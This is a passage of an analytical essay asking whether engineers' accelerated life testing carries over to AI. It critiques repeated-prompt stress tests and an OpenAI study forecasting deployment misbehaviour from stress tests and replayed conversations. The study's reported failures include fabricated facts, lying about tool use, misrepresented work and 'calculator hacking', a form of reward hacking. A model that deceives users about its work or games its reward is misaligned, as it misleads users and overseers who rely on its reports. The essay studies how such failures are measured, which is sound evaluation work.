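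AT&T's round battery is an expensive example of a long extrapolation that failed. The company designed the new lead-acid battery in 1972, and an accelerated test predicted it would last 70 years. According to Meeker, AT&T installed hundreds of thousands of these batteries during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of them.

### Comparing the shapes of failure times

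Failure times offer a partial check on whether stress has changed the failure mechanism. Engineers often describe these times with a Weibull distribution, whose scale sets how long units typically last and whose shape sets how closely failures cluster around that time. If stress only speeds up ageing, dividing every unit's lifetime by the same number, the scale falls but the shape stays the same. A clear change in shape suggests that the stress has had some other effect, and Meeker warns that simple acceleration models are not appropriate in that case.

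In *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT)*, university course notes, Maghsoodloo describes a test that fails the check. Engineers ran motor insulation designed for 180 °C to failure at four higher temperatures, with 10 units at each. At 190, 220 and 240 °C, the standard deviation of the lifetimes was between 14% and 17% of the mean. At 260 °C it was 39%, which Maghsoodloo takes as evidence of a different failure mechanism.

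Fitted to all four groups, the Arrhenius line predicts a mean life of about 11,460 hours at 180 °C. Without the 260 °C results, it predicts more than 12,000 hours. So suspect results at high stress can also make a prediction too pessimistic. The effect is small here because the design temperature is only 10 °C below the lowest test temperature.

The distribution of lifetimes can change shape without a new failure mechanism. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically cluster more closely as stress rises. Escobar and Meeker therefore let the spread vary with stress in a model of a superalloy, even though the data provide only weak evidence that it does. Assuming a constant spread could have made the metal's predicted life at low stress too long.

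An unchanged shape also does not prove that the mechanism is the same. Maghsoodloo analyses two groups of 20 circuits at different electrical stresses and estimates similar shapes of 1.84 and 1.98. But with groups of that size, the estimates would have to differ by about 60% before an engineer could confidently rule out chance, so a moderate real difference could easily go unnoticed.

The check would not work for the component with mechanisms A and B. A constant failure rate gives a Weibull shape of 1, and two independent constant rates add up to another constant rate. The shape is therefore 1 at both 55 °C and 125 °C, although the main cause of failure has changed from B to A. Testing more units would not reveal the change unless somebody examined why they failed.

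### HALT and "demonstrated" reliability

Engineers also use the term "accelerated test" for procedures meant to find a product's weaknesses rather than predict its life. In highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, they expose a few units to extreme conditions, mainly temperature and vibration, until the units break. They look for the root cause of each failure and then change the design or the manufacturing process. Escobar and Meeker call such tests qualitative, and call tests that predict life quantitative.

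HALT does not require an acceleration factor, but someone must judge whether each failure could happen in service. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which engineers made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused but that would never have occurred in use.

The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) advises against using HALT results to assess reliability, because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. It does not class HALT as a form of accelerated life testing. If engineers change the product in response to a HALT, the results also come from an earlier design than the one that goes into service.

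Collins, Freels and colleagues (2013) describe a significant conflict between testing to remove defects and testing to predict reliability, much like the one between debug testing and operational testing in software. The disagreement has lasted, and Collins, Huzurbazar and Warr (2024) found in *Highly accelerated life testing (HALT)* that statisticians still did not understand the method well.

Engineers confuse the two purposes when they use a very harsh test to "demonstrate" that a product is reliable. Thomas examines this practice in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a report for Sandia National Laboratories. In extreme cases, engineers test a handful of units, often from a pre-production batch, at a single stress far above normal. If few or none fail, they claim to have demonstrated a certain level of reliability in ordinary use. Thomas accepts that HALT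 can be useful for finding weaknesses, but he points out that the reliability claim depends on an assumed relation between stress and the probability of failure, which the engineers may not know.

Suppose an engineer runs five of the two-mechanism components for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and none fails. If the engineer assumes an acceleration factor of 78, the 5,000 hours of testing count as about 390,000 hours of service, which is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate in service is below 7.7 per million hours. The true rate is 11. At 125 °C the components fail about 112 times per million hours, so there is a 57% chance that all five pass the test and the engineer makes this false claim. A method with 95% confidence should produce a false claim at most 5% of the time. For mechanism B, which has a factor of 3.5, the same test result supports only a limit of about 173 failures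 per million hours.

A product can pass an accelerated test and still fail early in service. General Electric developed a cheaper refrigerator compressor between 1983 and 1986 and, according to Meeker, stopped its accelerated testing after a year without a single failure. By 1987 more than a million of the compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half. Virtually all of them would eventually have failed early, and General Electric spent more than $450 million replacing every one it could find.

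## Does the case for accelerated testing carry over to AI?

In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Hong, Lian and colleagues, a group of statisticians at Virginia Tech, asked which of the engineers' methods of acceleration would still make sense for software. They ruled out heat and voltage as stresses for an AI program and noted that software usually doesn't age. That left three ways to make an AI program's failures appear sooner.

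Use-rate acceleration means running the system more often. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day is likely to show a failure sooner than one that covers 20, other things being equal. Input-data acceleration means giving the system harder inputs, such as identical twins for face recognition, noisy images, or adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong answer). Environment acceleration means putting the system in situations its training data did not cover. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) applies the same scheme to agents. Its harsh conditions include content planted to trap the agent, corrupted memory, and tools that crash or return wrong values.

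Testers already do most of these things. The proposal adds the idea that their results could predict reliability in ordinary use. Hong and colleagues say the key step is to model the acceleration factor, which links the test to normal conditions, but they leave that modelling to future research. Their formula for a system's failure rate, which has the same form as the one for the shop's agent, shows why the modelling is difficult. Use-rate acceleration makes every troublesome situation arise more often by the same factor, so a tester can divide the failure rate in the test by that factor to recover the ordinary rate. Harder inputs and stranger environments increase the frequency of some situations far more than others, and may also change the chance of failure in them, so no single acceleration factor applies to the total failure rate.

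Use-rate acceleration does not reproduce changes that come with time rather than use. A washing machine's bearing can rust while idle, and although a program does not rust, its surroundings change. If the furniture shop replays a year of conversations in an afternoon, the agent gets a year of use, but the refund tool, prices and returns policy change only as much as they would in an afternoon. An agent that keeps a memory from one day to the next will also not build up a year of memories unless the tester recreates them in order.

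### The unknown-mechanism objection

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that accelerated testing cannot provide strong evidence that an image-recognition network is safe, because the method requires engineers to understand precisely why a product fails. For physical products, this is difficult but often feasible with physical models. An image classifier probably has many failure mechanisms that interact in complex ways, and nobody knows how to list them without testing. But a test finds only the failures that its images can trigger. If every test photograph shows an animal in good light, the errors may reveal some of the model's weak points, but they won't reveal that it fails in the dark.

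This objection hardly weakens the case for use-rate acceleration, because a tester who only repeats ordinary use doesn't need to know why the system fails. Goldman and Tsotsos object to that method for a different reason. Tests of how long hardware lasts assume that engineers picked the units more or less at random, and the equivalent for a classifier is a random sample of the images it will be given, which is usually impossible to collect. They allow exceptions, such as treating every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year as a random sample for that hospital, provided that its X-rays do not change much from year to year. A company with logs of its own chatbot's conversations is in a similar position, so this argument is weaker for a chatbot already in service than for a car that must drive on roads nobody has photographed.

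The unknown-mechanism objection is much stronger against tests that use harder inputs and stranger environments. One possible reply is that it sets a stricter standard for AI than engineers use for hardware. Arrhenius found his relationship by observation, and engineers rely on long experience with similar products when they can't get an answer from physics. An AI developer could build up such experience by measuring the same failure under stress and in use across successive models, and could then apply the usual ratio between the two to the next model.

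The shop's three models show how that could go wrong. For the current model, false confirmations were 400 times as frequent in the timeout test as in use. The factor was 333 for Candidate A and 69 for Candidate B. If the shop applied the current model's factor to Candidate B, it would predict 5 false confirmations per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure is 29. The factor changed because Candidate B failed more often in a situation that the test left out. A new version of a language model can differ from the last in this way without its developer knowing.

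Another reply is that testers can cause the faults themselves, in which case they know the mechanism. Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in a simulator with the software that a self-driving car uses to detect objects and work out its own position. They injected errors into separate modules and modelled how an error in one led to errors in the others. Their model fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent. So testers can study interacting mechanisms, at least in a system with separate parts and known faults. The experiment could not show how often those faults occur on the road, because the researchers chose when to inject them.

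Pan and colleagues come close to accepting the objection. They conclude that mechanisms identified in simulated tasks, or with faults that researchers invented, still need validation in the field before anyone can use them to estimate failure rates. For agents, they propose using accelerated tests more modestly, to learn how performance degrades and to check that the developer can detect a failure, contain it and recover. They calculate their own failure rates from records of ordinary road testing in California between 2017 and 2019, in which companies logged the miles driven and each time a car left autonomous mode.

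### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) forecasts numbers of failures. The method is to send a language model the same prompt many times, at several settings of a control called temperature, and count how often the response is unsafe or incoherent.

Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives every candidate a probability. If those probabilities are *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* they become

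$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model given a harmful request begins its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, "Sure" drops to 1.2%. At temperature 0, sampling always picks the most likely token, so "Sure" should never appear. In practice, responses at temperature 0 can still vary a little because of how the computers running the model divide the work.

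Broadwater tested four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The 90 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by the kinds of risk that regulations and company policies cover, with five prompts from each of 18 categories, including fraud, weapons and privacy. Broadwater collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified each response. "Safe and coherent" counted as a success, while "harmful", "non-refusal" and "gibberish" counted as failures.

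The statistics are simple. Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, like the toss of a biased coin, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. If *X* of *N* responses fail, the estimated failure rate is *X/N*. Five failures in 100 responses to one prompt give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Averaging over the prompts gives a rate for the model, and the forecast for *Q* queries is

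$$\text{expected failures} = Q \times \text{failure rate}.$$

For 100,000 queries, this comes to 19,504 failures for Gemma and 7,821 for GPT-OSS. The next table shows how those totals arise at temperature 0.

| Judge's label | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.36% | 1.26% |
| Non-refusal | 14.14% | 0.46% |
| Gibberish | 0.00% | 6.10% |
| All failures | 19.50% | 7.82% |

Almost four fifths of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, while nearly three quarters of Gemma's were non-refusals, so the comparison between them depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if everything in the table counts, 4.2 times if only harmful responses count, and 11.4 times if harmful responses and non-refusals count but gibberish does not.

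Some of the non-refusals may also be harmless. The judge's instructions define a non-refusal as any response to a harmful request without an explicit refusal, even one that only suggests a safe alternative. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen judgements by hand and recommends a further audit of the distinction between "safe" and "non-refusal", which affects the failure rates most.

### Does a higher temperature accelerate failure?

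Broadwater calls the method accelerated because it gathers evidence of unreliability faster than ordinary benchmarks do, and names temperature as one of the stresses that make hidden failures easier to observe. An initial calibration on Gemma offers modest support for this. The failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The rate at temperature 1 was about 1.4 times the rate at 0, a ratio that can be treated as an engineer's acceleration factor. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would need 53 independent responses at temperature 0 and 38 at temperature 1.

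In the main experiment, even this small effect mostly disappeared. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8, the supposed stress, barely changed the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma, and it lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%.

Most of that improvement must have come from a reduction in gibberish. Harmful responses and non-refusals together made up only 1.7 percentage points of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0, so eliminating them could not explain a fall of nearly five points. Plausibly, the model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself when it always chooses the most likely token, and a little randomness lets it break out of the loop.

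More generally, we should not expect a higher temperature to have a consistent effect on failures, because it makes the less likely choice more common, whether that choice is the failure or the refusal. If a model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time at temperature 1 and refuses otherwise, it will open with "Sure" 69% of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0. In the Arrhenius formula, by contrast, a higher temperature always speeds up a reaction with a positive activation energy.

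The choice of prompts affected the failure rate more than the temperature did. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time on the calibration prompts and 19.5% on the main set, a 3.5-fold difference even though the two sets covered similar risk categories. Across the whole temperature range, the difference was 1.4-fold.

Broadwater's forecasts don't use acceleration. They are based on results at temperature 0, and the calculation never converts a stressed failure rate into an ordinary one. This avoids extrapolation errors but leaves open which temperature counts as ordinary. Broadwater describes settings around 0.8 as closer to common deployments. A company that ran GPT-OSS at 0.8 should expect about 3,000 failures in 100,000 such queries, compared with the 7,821 forecast from temperature 0.

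### Failures per 100,000 queries of what?

Even at the right temperature, the forecast applies only to queries like the 90 in the test. Broadwater acknowledges that the estimates depend on the tested conditions, but also presents them as a direct estimate of risk "under realistic deployment conditions". A shop's customers rarely ask for help with weapons or fraud. If one query in 1,000 resembled the benchmark, Gemma's 19,504 failures per 100,000 would fall to about 20 per 100,000, plus any failures in the rest of the traffic.

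The ranking of the two models could also change. A customer's question about a delivery date cannot trigger Gemma's typical failure, not refusing a harmful request, but it can trigger gibberish. Suppose GPT-OSS produces gibberish in response to ordinary queries at a hundredth of its benchmark rate, while Gemma never fails on those queries. GPT-OSS would then fail about 69 times per 100,000 queries, more than three times as often as Gemma, even though Gemma fails more often on the benchmark.

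The mix of categories within the benchmark also does not match that of real harmful requests. Each of the 18 categories has five prompts and therefore a weight of 5.6%, so child sexual abuse counts as much as unfair market practices. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos list the conditions under which it gives reliable estimates, and one is that a trustworthy outside source supplies the size of each group. Equal quotas ensure that a test covers every category, but they do not show how common each category is.

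Collecting more responses will not correct a biased choice of prompts. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if an image's selection for a test has a correlation of just 0.1 with a model's success on it, testing half of all possible images gives an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of 100.

### Three samples or a hundred

Broadwater also claims that repeated sampling reveals failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. As evidence, the paper compares the 100 responses per prompt with a "shallow" test of three, using the same prompts and temperature. On the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so the two models looked almost equally safe. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

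Taking more samples cannot by itself produce such a gap. If a model fails on 20% of its responses, the expected failure rate is 20% whether the tester collects 3 responses per prompt or 100. The larger sample only reduces random error.

The scoring rules do not explain the gap either. A safe response scores 1, a non-refusal 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent response 0. Gemma's label rates at temperature 0 therefore imply an average score of

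$$0.8050 \times 1 + 0.1414 \times 0.5 = 0.876,$$

where 0.8050 is the share of safe responses. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives 0.924. The shallow test used 270 responses per model, and with independent responses chance would typically move Gemma's average by less than 0.02, yet the reported score is 0.10 higher. Even full marks for every non-refusal would raise Gemma only to 0.946.

A companion paper from April 2026 makes the gap harder to explain. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes the same method and the same four models but reports using about 225 prompts. Without deep sampling, at only three responses per prompt, it reports failure rates between 7% and 11% for three of the models and 31.9% for the fourth.

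The companion paper also describes the score of 0.5 differently, as applying to "refusal or partial compliance". Taken literally, that would lower the scores of models that refuse harmful requests, so it cannot explain why those scores were so high. Broadwater warns that the benchmark scores apply to whole prompts and the failure rates to single responses. If each prompt's score came from the best of its three responses, for example, the average would be higher. But neither paper explains the discrepancy. The two papers also disagree about temperature, since the companion reports that failures increase at higher settings in the main experiment.

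Taking more samples raises the chance of seeing at least one failure on a given prompt. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three of three trials and a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 of 100. The share of prompts with no observed failures therefore falls as testing continues, as it did for all four models. This is a good reason not to call a prompt safe after three responses without a failure, but it does not show that the shallow test underestimated the average failure rate.

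If the aim is to estimate that average, different prompts are usually worth more than extra repeats. With *P* randomly chosen prompts and *N* responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{B}{P}+\frac{W}{PN},$$

where *B* measures how much the failure rate varies between prompts and *W* how much responses vary within a prompt. Repetition reduces only the second term. The companion paper found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures in the shallow test, and that several of these failed all three times, which suggests that *B* is large.

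If each prompt either always or never failed, the standard error of the 19.5% estimate for Gemma would be about 4.2 percentage points, however many times Broadwater repeated the 90 prompts. With one response to each of 9,000 different prompts, it would be 0.4 points. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater accounts for this by resampling prompts to calculate the error bars. Broadwater puts the cost of 50 responses to each of 225 prompts at about 95 cents per model, which would also pay for one response to each of 11,250 different prompts.

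### Where the analogy holds

Repeated testing under unchanged conditions works for AI much as it does for washing machines. If the shop draws conversations at random from its logs and runs its agent on them with the same temperature, instructions and tools as in deployment, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in that traffic, and the shop doesn't need a theory of why the agent fails. The shop can do months of this testing in a day by running many copies of the agent at once. It needs further assumptions to forecast much rarer failures from a limited sample.

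Testing a single prompt many times is useful when someone will repeat it in deployment. A hostile user who gets a refusal can press "try again". If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response, and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one. Neither an average over many prompts nor three trials of this prompt would reveal that risk.

Stress testing is also still useful for finding weaknesses, as HALT is for hardware. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS often produces gibberish at temperature 0, and a developer can act on that result immediately by trying a higher temperature. Pan and colleagues describe a similar use by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who attacked an image classifier with altered pictures at several strengths, retrained it, and tracked how its accuracy fell and recovered. Pan and colleagues also cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who injected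 faults into the web traffic between an agent and other services. Reliability in those experiments depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model, so a developer may be able to fix some weaknesses without retraining.

A weakness found this way may still be an artifact of the test. Hong and colleagues cite a comparison by Fremont and colleagues (2020), who ran a self-driving car through scenarios in a simulator and then tried to reproduce them on a physical track. Of the scenarios that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

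## Do stress-test results predict misbehaviour rates in deployment?

OpenAI has made a similar comparison for chatbots, using real users instead of a test track. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts based on test results with the rates at which ChatGPT's models later failed in use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Automated graders checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are harmful or disallowed content, such as harassment or feeding a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

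The stress test in the comparison is Challenging Prompts, a collection of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI publishes its models' scores on these prompts in its system cards, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21% of the harassment prompts but in 0.063% of its responses to ordinary users. Developers don't expect the two rates to match, but they would like to know whether a new model that does worse than the old one on the test will also do worse in deployment.

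The rival method, deployment simulation, replays ordinary conversations. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. The share of those responses that graders mark as failures is the forecast for the new model. The sample keeps roughly the mix of situations that occurs in use, so replay isn't a stress test, but it gives an idea of how well anyone could have forecast the same failures. After each release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the forecast with the failure rate they find. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcome, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

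### Predicting rises and falls

The easiest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, all disallowed content. With the study's three changes of model, that gives 27 cases. The table shows how many forecasts were correct, and two of its rows exclude extremism.

| Cases | Number | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
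|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Rate in use changed less than that | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All, without extremism | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 13 large changes, where replay scored 92% and Challenging Prompts 54%. It makes sense to set the 14 small changes aside. Random guessing would get about seven of them right, and some are tiny, such as the fall in the self-harm rate from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Failure rates also drift while a single model is in service, often by more than they change when the next model replaces it.

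Extremism is rare, but it has a disproportionate effect on the result. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test produced three ties, which the study counts as misses. In deployment, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. Counting the ties as misses is fair because the test gave developers no warning. But the ties show that the prompts were too easy or too few, not that the test predicted changes in the wrong direction.

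The set seems to have been small. Later models scored 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 on it, which would match four, two and one failures out of 53 prompts. If the set had 53 prompts, a model that failed on 1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance of passing them all.

Replay's lead over Challenging Prompts on the large changes therefore comes from five cases: three ties on extremism and two on violent wrongdoing. This is weak evidence that replay is generally better at predicting direction.

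### Violent wrongdoing

Stress-test and deployment results differ most clearly in the category of violent wrongdoing, which covers responses that help with requests about violent harm or related crimes.

| Model | Failures in use, per 100,000 responses | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2 | 1.8% | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.7 | 4.1% | 208 |
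| GPT-5.2 | 24.9 | 2.1% | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 2.9% | 182 |

The test and deployment rates moved in opposite directions at all three changes of model, and the deployment rate changed by more than 1.5-fold at two of them. GPT-5 scored best of the four models on the test but had the highest failure rate in deployment. A developer who chose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the test alone would have picked GPT-5, which failed nearly twice as often in deployment. The last column is the closest equivalent here to an engineer's acceleration factor, and it quadruples from one model to the next.

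A change in what users asked for probably does not explain this, because when GPT-5.1 answered conversations from GPT-5's deployment, the replay gave a rate of 14.3 per 100,000, down from 26.1 for GPT-5. The new model seems to have behaved better in ordinary conversations and worse on the hard prompts, the reverse of the furniture shop's Candidate B.

Noise is another possible explanation, because the test scores differ by only a few percentage points. In the April card, GPT-5.5 failed on 2.1% of the prompts about violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports 6.0% for GPT-5.5, although the scores of the three older models in both cards did not change. OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores come from recent versions of each model and that evaluations vary somewhat. Even so, the 3.9-point increase for nominally the same model is larger than any difference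 between models in the table.

Replay was also wrong about the direction of some changes. It forecast a fall in violent wrongdoing from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate rose by about a quarter. Both methods forecast a fall in sexual content between the same two models, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

### From test scores to rates

To forecast a rate from Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues needed a conversion. For each category they assumed that

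$$q = e^{\beta}x^{\alpha},$$

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the test and *q* its rate in use. If *α* is 1, the two rise in proportion and a single acceleration factor works for every model. If *α* is 0, the test score tells the developer nothing about use. They estimated *α* and *β* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test score. That means fitting two unknowns to three points.

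The fitted *α* is negative for two of the eight categories in which the test found failures. Calculated from the published rates, it is about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content, so the formula predicts fewer failures in deployment for a model that fails more often on the test. There is no obvious reason for this, and with three points the negative values may be little more than chance. For GPT-5.4, the formula predicted 23.7 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000, against a true rate of 15.9, and 53.9 cases of sexual content, against 110.2.

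Among the categories where the test had previously found failures, the largest error was for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt in this category, so the formula forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000. The true rate was 11.4, 16 times the forecast and close to GPT-5.2's rate. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on the test prompts that earlier models had failed, but it still failed on other prompts.

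Replay came closer in six of the nine categories. To test whether this was luck, the study scored each forecast *p* against the outcome, in which *K* of *N* responses failed:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category. They then calculated how often the average difference would favour replay at least as much as it did if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them met that condition, so *p* = 0.047.

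That figure changed as the team revised its analysis. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set of forecasts gives *p* = 0.135 and the second 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in their calculation for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it improved the stress test's forecasts and raised *p* to 0.047, and they say that this result should not count as confirmatory. They deserve credit for reporting all three versions, but a result that changes this much with the details of the analysis, and ends up just under the usual threshold of 0.05, is weak support.

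### Assuming that nothing changes

Replay did not beat the much simpler forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that replay is better). The average depended mostly on three categories. Replay's gain on lying about tools almost cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

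Across all three releases, replayed and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5-fold. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well with the actual rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, replay's correlation is about 0.88, while assuming that nothing changes gives a correlation of 0.87 and a median error that is again about 1.5-fold.

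Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours the simple assumption that rates won't change. Replay was closer than this assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This supports replay, but less than it seems to, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories whose rates changed. Before a release, the developer doesn't know which categories those will be.

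### The commonest failures in use

The next table gives the ten most common failures of GPT-5.4 and the two kinds of wrongdoing, in cases per 100,000 responses. A dash means Challenging Prompts has no prompts for that category.

| Failure | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 267.7 | 127.2 | – |
| Misrepresented work | 259.1 | 256.0 | 281.2 | – |
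| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 244.0 | 339.0 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 65.0 | 198.2 | – |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 11.0 | 1.7 | – |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 34.5 | 49.0 | 15.4 | – |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 12.6 | 10.6 | – |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
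| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 |

The four most common failures all mislead the user about facts or about the model's own work. Together they make up 72% of the flags in the 20 categories, and Challenging Prompts covers none of them. The nine categories it does cover make up 19%. All of the top four can occur without a hostile user, for example when a customer of the furniture shop asks whether a refund has gone through.

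Replay did best at predicting how often models lie about tools. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay forecast the new rate to within 5%. A developer could not have seen the increase coming from the Challenging Prompts scores alone.

Challenging Prompts can still be a useful test, because the most common failures are not necessarily the most harmful. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content involving minors 12.3 times per 100,000 responses, and most people would consider one such response worse than 20 overconfident answers. OpenAI also has other tests for deception, but the study does not compare their results with deployment.

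The rates depend on the graders, which are also GPT-5 models. For deception, the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. A response counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. The July card describes the grader for this category as less precise than the others, and the April card lists OpenAI's privacy process, which removes identifying details from conversations, as a suspected cause of false alarms. Fabricated facts, the most common failure in the table, may therefore be less common than they appear.

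Grading errors affect stress tests too. GPT-5.5 seemed to fail on 13% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate, until OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit. A forecast that matched the measured deployment rate would not expose such a mistake, because the same grader marks the simulated and real conversations and could wrongly flag permitted translations in both, making both rates too high.

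Besides business customers and file attachments, the sample of ChatGPT conversations leaves out Temporary Chats and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out might well ask about different things.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in its web browser and passes them off as searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Its rate there was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the three releases that OpenAI forecast.

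OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. Developers train such models partly by trial and error, automatically rewarding good attempts, and a model that is reward hacking has learned to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. The classification suggests that GPT-5.1's training rewarded using the search tool even when the search was useless, although Williams and colleagues do not identify the reward responsible. If that is right, training caused the behaviour, and an arithmetic question is enough to trigger it in deployment, without any pressure on the model.

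No earlier model had produced calculator hacking, so a test built from past failures could not have included it, but replay could. OpenAI later ran its automated audit, in which another model searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list, on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and the audit found calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues regard this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. A similar audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit notices any new failure with at least ten cases in the sample, there is probably no undiscovered kind more frequent than about 3 per 100,000.

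Replay badly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the true figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared when it had tripled.

The main cause seems to have been the mismatch between the replay's software and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The failure depends on how a model uses its browser, so a slightly different set-up could plausibly suppress it. Even a replay of ordinary conversations can therefore miss a common failure when one detail of the environment is wrong.

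OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the following generation. The company had changed its simulation considerably by then, so the earlier miss may not apply to this result, but only counting cases in deployment can show whether the failure has gone.

### Replaying public conversations

Every number in this comparison comes from OpenAI, which trained the models, chose the categories, wrote the graders and holds the conversation data. Outsiders cannot check the numbers on the same data, but they can replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well that works. Both also co-wrote the main study, so this is not an independent replication.

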